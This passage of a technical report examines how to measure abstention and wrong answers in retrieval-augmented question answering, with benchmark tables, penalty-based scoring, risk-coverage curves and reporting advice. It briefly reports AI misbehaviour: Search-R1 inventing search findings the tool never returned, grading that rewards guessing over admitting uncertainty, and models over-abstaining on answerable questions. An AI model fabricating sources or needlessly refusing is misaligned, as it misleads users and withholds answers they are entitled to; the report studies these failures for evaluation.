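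| CRAG | 58.7 / 26.9 | 52.9 / 25.1 | 24.1 / 41.9 | 10.0 / 46.6 |
| SKR | 25.5 / 55.8 | 23.1 / 56.5 | 19.5 / 58.7 | 17.1 / 60.2 |
| DRAGIN | 20.3 / 66.8 | 20.2 / 66.2 | 16.3 / 68.2 | 14.2 / 68.4 |

With DRAGIN, the model abstains on about two thirds of the questions whatever the documents contain, much as it does with no documents at all, so retrieval provides little benefit that noise could remove. Correctness falls only 6.1 points between no noise and only noise, compared with 65.3 for plain RAG, and a chart of correctness alone would therefore make DRAGIN look very robust.

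DRAGIN helps when every document is noise. Its lost credit is 17.4 points, compared with 47.4 for plain RAG, and its correctness is nearly twice as high, but turning off the search would give about the same results.

The same kind of method can produce wrong answers in a model that is less likely to abstain. When SKR kept useful evidence out of the answer, Qwen mostly abstained, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly answered badly. With SKR and ten gold documents, Llama scored 41.5 on correctness and abstained on only 11.8% of the questions. It lost 46.7 points on the questions it attempted, compared with 13.5 under plain RAG.

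CRAG made Qwen's abstentions less accurate, raising the rejection rate by 13.1 points when all the documents were gold but by only 1.4 points when all were noise. It did better against false documents in the fixed mixtures. With Llama 3.1 8B, correctness rose from 46.8 to 54.8 when 30% of the documents were distracting, but fell from 75.2 to 65.1 when 10% were.

Chain-of-Note had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered more questions, including many it should have declined, and its lost credit rose to 71.7 points when the context contained only noise. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the notes made abstention more accurate, raising the rejection rate by 21.3 points with only noise but by 3.1 points with gold documents. Notes seem to help a model that otherwise answers everything.

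Simpler changes, such as adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, can also backfire. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) found that this led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average score of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions they still answered. That difference is too small to rule out chance, and 76% of the abandoned answers had scored at least 0.5, so the example removed mostly decent answers.

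Another shortcut is to shorten the context. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of RAG systems that run offline, keeping only the three best sentences made replies 2.9 times faster. The answer still appeared in 96% of the shortened contexts, yet correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. Abstention rose by 30 points on answerable questions and by only 14 on unanswerable questions about the same topics. The model may need the surrounding text to recognise that a sentence answers the question.

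### Checking the documents before the model answers

A separate program can decide whether the documents support an answer and call the language model only if they do. The developer can then adjust the decision without retraining the language model.

Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, trained small classifiers for this job. The classifier reads a question and a document together and labels the pair as supported or unsupported. RoBERTa-large, one of the better ones, has only 355 million parameters. The table gives accuracy on two sets of reading questions, in percent:

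| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained for the task | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5 | 98.1 |

The classifier does better than asking Llama 3.1 8B and, by the paper's figures, uses about one-fifteenth of the computation per question. Asking the 1-billion-parameter model is barely better than chance. The classifier is less reliable on medical search results, where its accuracy was 75.7%, though GPT-4o's was only 76.1%.

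Accuracy still combines the two kinds of error. If half of the questions were answerable, a classifier with 90% accuracy could have wrongly blocked anywhere from none to 20% of the answerable ones. Abbes and colleagues also tested only single documents and didn't cover contradictions. A false document that clearly states an answer would probably pass as support. Setiawan's remedy, a second pass without documents, lost many good answers.

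A system can use even less compute by reusing the scores that its search step already produces and abstaining when the best one is low, but these scores measure only relevance. *Signed but Steerable* used AUROC to measure how well three kinds of score separate answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

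| Score | SQuAD | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Model that reads question and passage together | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Question-answering model's preference for an answer over "no answer" | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The system that scored best on one set scored worst on the other, and each set's top scorer had been trained on that set. Developers therefore need to calibrate a threshold on their own questions.

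Questions that require reasoning are harder. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) found that the top search score had an AUROC of about 0.75 for two retrievers on ordinary searches. For ReasonIR, a retriever built for reasoning, the AUROC was 0.62 on ordinary searches and close to chance on logical ones. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proposes also looking at the pattern of scores, such as the gap between the first passage's score and the rest.

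The type of noise used for calibration also matters. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, models readily rejected random passages but often wrongly accepted on-topic search results as evidence. A threshold calibrated on random passages would probably fail on these on-topic results, where it is most needed.

### A search tool that can return nothing

Some systems let the model write its own searches and try again if the results are poor, but an ordinary search tool gives the model no sign that a search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) had the tool replace the passages with a short message that began "No reliable results were found for this query".

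They ran 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA twice, once with the full Wikipedia index and once after deleting the articles that contained the evidence. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B abstained on an average of 23% of the unanswerable questions with the ordinary tool and 97% with the message. Adding an instruction to the system prompt had far less effect.

The 97% comes from a perfect trigger. The researchers knew which questions were unanswerable, so the message appeared on all of their searches and never on an answerable question. The result shows that these models obey the message, but a real system also has to detect the failed search. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on Natural Questions with more realistic triggers, in percent:

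| Trigger | Message shown, unanswerable | Message shown, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Correct, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15.2 | 31.5 |
| Pattern of search scores | 16.0 | 5.4 | 25.7 | 31.1 |
| Relevance model, strict | 25.7 | 4.3 | 29.2 | 31.5 |
| Relevance model, looser | 46.3 | 8.2 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Language model as judge | 61.1 | 28.4 | 53.7 | 30.4 |
| Perfect | 100.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 | 31.5 |

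The looser relevance model looks like a good compromise. It tripled correct abstention and reduced correct answers by less than one point. The judging model raised abstention further, but it showed the message on more than a quarter of the answerable questions. Qwen3-8B lost few correct answers as a result, perhaps because it would have got most of those questions wrong anyway. Qwen3-32B lost more on HotpotQA, where the judging model cut its correct answers from 32.0% to 24.0%. The tables give no abstention rate for answerable questions, so the full effect of the false alarms is unknown.

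The tool has to withhold the poor passages. When it returned them below a warning about low confidence, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 20.6% of the unanswerable Natural Questions, even with the perfect trigger. Replacing the passages with the message and a suggestion to answer "unknown" raised the abstention rate to 94.9%.

After receiving the message, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered from memory anyway, and were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions. Answering from memory is often acceptable under the combined standard, but not for a user who needs a source. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time. Its training rewarded only exact correct answers and never "unknown". In 72% of its wrong replies after the message, its reasoning described findings that the tool never returned.

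## Comparing systems when wrong answers and abstentions cost differently

A developer who has tried several of these changes often ends up with one version of the system that gives more correct answers and another that gives fewer wrong ones. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, a difference that accuracy does not measure.

The case for publishing separate figures has four premises:

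1. A wrong answer and an abstention usually cost the user different amounts. Someone told that the ferry began in 1961 may print the date in a guidebook, while someone told "insufficient information" can look elsewhere.
2. The size of the difference depends on the use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that attempts that might fail are useful in coding but that models should never make up facts.
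3. A single score fixes the relative cost in advance. Readers can't undo that choice from the score alone.
4. The three separate shares let readers calculate a score using whatever cost suits them.

One objection to reporting the rates separately is that people need a single ranking. A company choosing among twenty models doesn't want to weigh sixty percentages, and developers tend to optimise whichever number the leaderboard ranks by. A score that deducts points for wrong answers would provide a ranking and discourage guessing.

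This is a good argument for replacing accuracy as the headline figure. But somebody has to choose the deduction for a wrong answer, and one that suits a quiz app would be dangerous in a hospital. Also publishing the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions takes little effort and lets the hospital rank the systems itself.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The simplest score of this kind is:

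score = correct share − λ × wrong share

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for a wrong answer, measured in correct answers, and an abstention scores zero. With λ = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy. With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels three correct ones.

The penalty also determines when answering is worthwhile. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − λ × (1 − p)

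Since abstaining scores zero, answering pays when this is positive, which means:

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

| λ | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this rule to Chow's 1970 work. The same threshold applies to a whole system, which scores above zero only if its accuracy on attempted questions exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). Below that, it would score lower than a system that never answered.

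### When Qwen overtakes Llama

The Magic Mushroom results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B show how much the penalty matters. Using lost credit as an approximation for wrong answers, the two models' scores are equal when:

λ = Llama's lead in correctness ÷ Llama's extra lost credit

At 50% noise, this is 11.0 ÷ 4.6, or about 2.4. The last two columns of the table show the penalty at which each model's own score falls to zero.

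| Noise | Llama's lead in correctness | Llama's extra lost credit | Qwen overtakes at λ | Llama reaches zero at λ | Qwen reaches zero at λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4 | 0.0 | Never | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 18.3 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 17.4 | 15.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
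| 100% | 10.6 | 28.7 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

With clean context, Qwen doesn't score higher than the other model at any penalty for wrong answers, because the penalty lowers both models' scores by the same amount. As the context gets noisier, Qwen moves ahead at smaller penalties.

Qwen can outscore Llama and still not be worth using. At 90% noise, Qwen moves ahead at λ = 1.1, but both scores are already below zero, so the user would be better off with no answers. Both scores are also below zero when Qwen moves ahead at 10%, 70% and 100% noise. Qwen beats both Llama and giving no answers only at 30% and 50% noise, and only for a range of penalties. At 50%, that range is narrow, from about 2.4 to 3.3.

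These break-even points are rough, especially where the gap in lost credit is small. If Llama's extra lost credit at 50% noise were one point higher or lower, the break-even penalty would be 2.0 or 3.1, respectively.

A real system also receives a mixture of good and bad contexts. Suppose the search returns only noise for one question in five and only gold documents for the rest. Qwen then overtakes the other model at λ = 2.0, where both score about 20 points. If the search fails on only one question in ten, Qwen overtakes at 3.9, where both score roughly zero. Choosing between these models therefore requires estimating how often the search fails as well as setting a value for λ.

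### Why accuracy encourages guessing

When λ is zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist, because developers choose data, training methods and model versions partly by benchmark scores.

The argument first appeared in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which also applies it to RAG. Better search means a model has to guess on fewer questions, but when the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the preprint, nine graded answers as either right or wrong, and none gave full credit for admitting uncertainty.

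Kalai and colleagues also showed that judging systems by accuracy can make a useful safeguard look worse. They gave four large models 4,326 factual questions without saying how they would score the answers. In a second condition, each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained.

The researchers published each system's accuracy and its score at λ = 1. Those two figures are enough to recover all three shares, shown here in percent as correct / wrong / abstained:

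| Model | Without the check | With the check | Check pays if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 0.30 |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 points and correct answers by 7. Ignoring the extra computation, the check is worthwhile for all four models if the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over half the value of a correct one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, because accuracy fell for every model.

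### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. That reward gives the same threshold as a penalty of λ = 3. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

This proposal justifies a single ranking better than a fixed penalty does. A model that adjusted its caution to whatever penalty it was given could be the best choice for both the quiz app and the hospital. The preprint makes this point and adds that without a stated threshold, no single model will generally be best.

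So far, models adjust too little to the stated penalty. The four large models abstained more as it rose, but without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero at λ = 3 and λ = 9.

The small models that Moon tested barely adjusted to the stated threshold. Moon asked 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, short factual questions without documents. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate instead of raising it, by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

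An abstention rate above 90% has little room to rise, which might explain part of the first result. It can't explain the second, because four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Google's Gemma 3 27B falls in between. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, it abstained when its confidence fell below about 39% if given no threshold. If its confidence were accurate, this would be the best policy for λ = 0.63. It adjusted when given explicit thresholds, but a one-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

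A developer therefore can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to make a small model suitably cautious. A user with an unusual penalty still needs the separate shares to judge whether the model is suitable.

### Risk–coverage curves

If a system gives each answer a confidence score, the developer can adjust its caution without changing the prompt by withholding every answer that scores below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, it also lowers the *risk*, the share of attempted questions that get a wrong answer.

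Suppose a system drafts answers to ten questions, and we list them from most to least confident:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Four possible cutoffs give these results:

| Answers given | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Risk | Points, λ = 0 | Points, λ = 1 | Points, λ = 3 |
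|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| First 5 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 20% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| First 7 | 70% | 6 | 1 | 14% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| All 10 | 100% | 7 | 3 | 30% | 7 | 4 | −2 |

Plotting risk against coverage for every cutoff gives the *risk–coverage curve*. The best point on it depends on the penalty λ. Answering everything is best at λ = 0, answering seven questions at λ = 1, and answering four at λ = 3.

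A published rejection rate describes only one of these points. A fair comparison would use the same coverage for both systems, or the whole curve. Suppose a second system answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, a risk of 20%. The first system has a risk of 30% when it answers all ten questions, but its risk is also 20% when it answers five. The gap between 30% and 20% therefore shows only that the second system has a stricter cutoff.

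The shape of the curve shows how well the confidence scores work. If the scores were useless, withholding low-confidence answers would be like withholding answers at random, and the risk would stay roughly flat.

Moon's experiment gives three points from real models. The method asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied a cutoff outside the model. Averaged over the 12 versions, the results were:

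| Cutoff | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% |

Here the cutoff did control coverage. At 50%, the method scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line, which left coverage at 7–9% whatever the threshold. Moon attributes the higher score mainly to answering more questions, because at equal coverage the confidence scores were not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer.

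The calibration used labels from the same questions as the test, which is a favourable setup. When Moon calibrated on trivia questions and tested on a different collection, the score with a 75% cutoff fell below the score for always abstaining.

Researchers sometimes summarise the curve in one number, such as the *prediction rejection ratio*. It is 0 if rejecting answers by confidence score works no better than chance and 1 if it always removes wrong answers first. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the best method averaged 0.644 across five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on questions with one correct answer, but only 0.392 on similar questions with several acceptable answers. When a question has several good answers, the model spreads its probability among them, which can look like doubt. A curve from one set of questions may therefore not apply to another.

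### A high rejection rate is easy to achieve

A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on RGB's noise-only test, where no real model reached 50%, and its wrong-answer rate would be zero. Only testing it on questions it should answer would show that it is useless.

Real systems can drift towards this behaviour. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a controller to decide how many passages to retrieve for each question, or whether to abstain before searching. When the reward heavily favoured low cost, the controller abstained on 95.5% of 200 test questions and got 1.5% right.

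Nunepalli blames a reward that favored abstaining too much, but that can't be the whole explanation, because always retrieving two passages earned a much better average reward than the trained controller (−0.02 against −0.36). The training method taught the controller to pick whichever action was most often best, without accounting for how much each mistake would reduce the reward. The test is small, but the controller would probably have looked excellent if judged by its rejection rate on the unanswerable questions.

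*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing both questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. It began with 100 questions that leading models could all answer from a supporting passage. Language models then introduced flaws into the questions or passages, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or an ambiguous name. The model being tested should still answer if the flaw is mild, but if it is more serious, the model should abstain and give a code for the type of flaw. This produced 1,600 test cases with one passage each. A second set of 1,506 cases used ten passages each.

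The benchmark reports four main measures, using "refusal" for what this report calls abstention:

- **Answer accuracy** is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Refusal accuracy** is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains and identifies the right type of flaw.
- **False refusal rate** is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.
- **Missed refusal rate** is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers.

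On the single-passage set, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a false refusal rate of 62.8% and a missed refusal rate of 4.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini had rates of 17.8% and 21.5%. Across the models tested, the two rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other.

Which of these two models is better depends on the mix of questions as well as the penalty. Suppose half of a user's questions are answerable and the models answer those correctly whenever they try, a reasonable approximation because wrong answers to answerable questions were rare. Per 100 questions of each kind, GPT-4o gives 45 fewer correct answers than o4-mini but also about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if λ exceeds 2.6. If 80% of the questions are answerable, λ would have to exceed 10.

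Two details make GPT-4o's figures less certain. The "answerable" cases contained mild flaws, so 62.8% doesn't measure over-abstention on clean documents. Also, Muhamed and colleagues report elsewhere that GPT-4o abstained on 88.4% of the unanswerable questions, which would mean it answered 11.6% of them, not 4.3%. Using 11.6% raises the break-even penalty for an even mix from 2.6 to about 4.5.

Refusal accuracy was low for small models. In the OLMo 2 family, it rose from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. For Llama 3.1, it roughly tripled between 8 and 70 billion, while answer accuracy slightly declined. But a model gets no credit for abstaining if it states the wrong reason, and even GPT-4o gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its refusals. The low scores may therefore reflect wrong reasons as much as failures to abstain.

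RefusalBench also averages answer accuracy and refusal accuracy into one score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scores about 65%, with an answer accuracy of 57.7% and a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. A model with those two figures reversed would get the same score, although it would suit different users.

### Which questions to divide by

Researchers who agree on what counts as a wrong answer can still calculate different error rates, because they can divide the number of wrong answers by all questions, by attempted questions or by questions the model did not answer correctly.

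Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, uses the third method for its "hallucination rate". The denominator includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The test also has a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the penalised score with λ = 1.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. The table compares it with an invented model that answers 40% correctly and 30% wrongly, and abstains on the other 30%. For simplicity, the table treats Fable's remaining replies as abstentions.

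| Wrong answers divided by | Claude Fable 5.1 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 30% |
| Attempted questions | 24% | 43% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 69% | 50% |

The invented model gives more wrong answers and its answers are less reliable, yet it has the lower "hallucination rate". The third measure is still useful for the narrower purpose of estimating how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer. But a model that learns more facts can get a worse rate simply because the rate is calculated over fewer failures.

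A different model leads each of the three rankings that Artificial Analysis publishes. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Confusing the denominators can seriously distort a result. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate in an earlier version of the test as wrong answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of total answers because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly. It answered 88% of those wrongly, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its reported net score of 13.

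For RAG, the share of all questions is the best starting point because readers can calculate the other two rates from it and the correct share.

### How certain the figures are

A rate measured on a limited number of questions has some random error. If each question gives an independent yes-or-no result, an approximate 95% interval is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of questions)

Qwen2.5-7B's rejection rate of 13.8% on 1,584 clean-context questions is uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points either way. With 200 questions, the same rate would be uncertain by 4.8 points.

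When two systems answer the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise. Suppose system A gives wrong answers to 200 of 1,000 questions and system B to 170. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a difference of 3.0 percentage points, plus or minus 3.4, which could easily be chance. But if both systems are wrong on 140 of the same questions, only A is wrong on 60 and only B on 30. The paired interval is then 3.0 plus or minus 1.9 points, and the difference is probably real.

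Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' results on randomly chosen questions and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. The test also works for graded scores. Moon repeatedly drew new random samples from the test questions and used the same sample for every model, so the intervals also compare models on the same questions.

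Neither method accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompt or the random selection of noise documents. Estimating that uncertainty requires rerunning the test with different prompts and noise documents.

### What to report

A useful results table separates questions by whether the context contains the answer, and then by noise level. It should also distinguish contexts with no answer from contexts with a false one, since small models behave very differently in the two cases. The following figures are invented, with 500 questions in each row and all shares in percent:

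| Context | Noise | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0% | 82 ± 3.4 | 10 ± 2.6 | 8 ± 2.4 |
| Answerable | 50% | 70 ± 4.0 | 18 ± 3.4 | 12 ± 2.8 |
| Answerable | 80% | 55 ± 4.4 | 27 ± 3.9 | 18 ± 3.4 |
| Unanswerable, no answer given | 100% | 4 ± 1.7 | 16 ± 3.2 | 80 ± 3.5 |
| Unanswerable, false answer given | 100% | 5 ± 1.9 | 45 ± 4.4 | 50 ± 4.4 |

Suppose a reader expects 90% of questions to resemble the second row and 10% to resemble the last. The system scores 42.8 points at λ = 1 but only 1.4 at λ = 3, which is barely better than having no system. Its overall accuracy is 63.5% in both cases, so a reader given only that figure would miss the difference.

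The table needs some accompanying details before anyone can compare it with another system's results:

| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full wording, including whether the model may abstain or answer from memory |
| System | The model version, compression, retriever and any confidence cutoff |
| Documents | How the testers chose the gold and noise documents, and whether anyone checked them |
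| Scoring | The rules for partial answers, hedged answers and unreadable replies |
| Abstentions | The detection method, with its precision and recall on replies from the tested models |
| Comparisons | The difference in each share on the same questions, with a paired test or interval |
| Caution | A risk–coverage curve if the system has confidence scores, or results from several prompts if it doesn't |
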